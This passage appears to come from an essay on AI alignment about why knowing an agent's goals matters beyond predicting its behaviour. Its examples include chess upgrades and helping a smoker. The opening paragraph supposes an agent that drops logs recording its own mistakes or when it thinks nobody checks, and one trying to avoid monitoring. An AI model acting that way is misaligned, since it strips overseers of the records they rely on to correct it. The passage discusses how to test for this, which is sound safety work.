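A good prediction of what an agent will do is often enough. To decide whether to let it handle a company's files, we need to know whether it will keep the logs when it is under time pressure, when the logs record its own mistakes, and when it thinks nobody is checking. The maximiser, the minimiser and the agent with a fixed habit do the same thing in all these cases, so we don't have to decide which of them we have. An agent that merely overdoes its instructions and one that is trying to avoid monitoring would probably behave differently if monitoring didn't get in the way of the task, and we can test that without settling what either of them really wants.

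Such predictions have limits, because nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far an agent's past behaviour constrains what it will do in a new environment, assuming that the agent relies on an internal model of the world. Their bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone. Evidence from inside the agent might allow better predictions.

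Knowing the goal matters more when we plan to change the system. Suppose our chess program keeps losing its queen because it looks only three moves ahead. A faster computer would fix this by letting it look further. If the program instead values positions without its queen, a faster computer would help it lose the queen sooner. Both explanations may fit all its games so far, but they lead us to expect opposite results from the upgrade. Similarly, a model that tries to do something harmful but isn't capable enough is a worse starting point for a more capable successor than a model that isn't trying.

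We also need to know the goal if we want an AI system to help people get what they want, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann started with. Even if a system could predict everything a smoker does, that wouldn't settle whether it should remind him to buy cigarettes or help him stop. The answer depends on whether his smoking is a mistake by his own standards. He may say that it is, but the system then has to decide whether to go by what he says or what he does.
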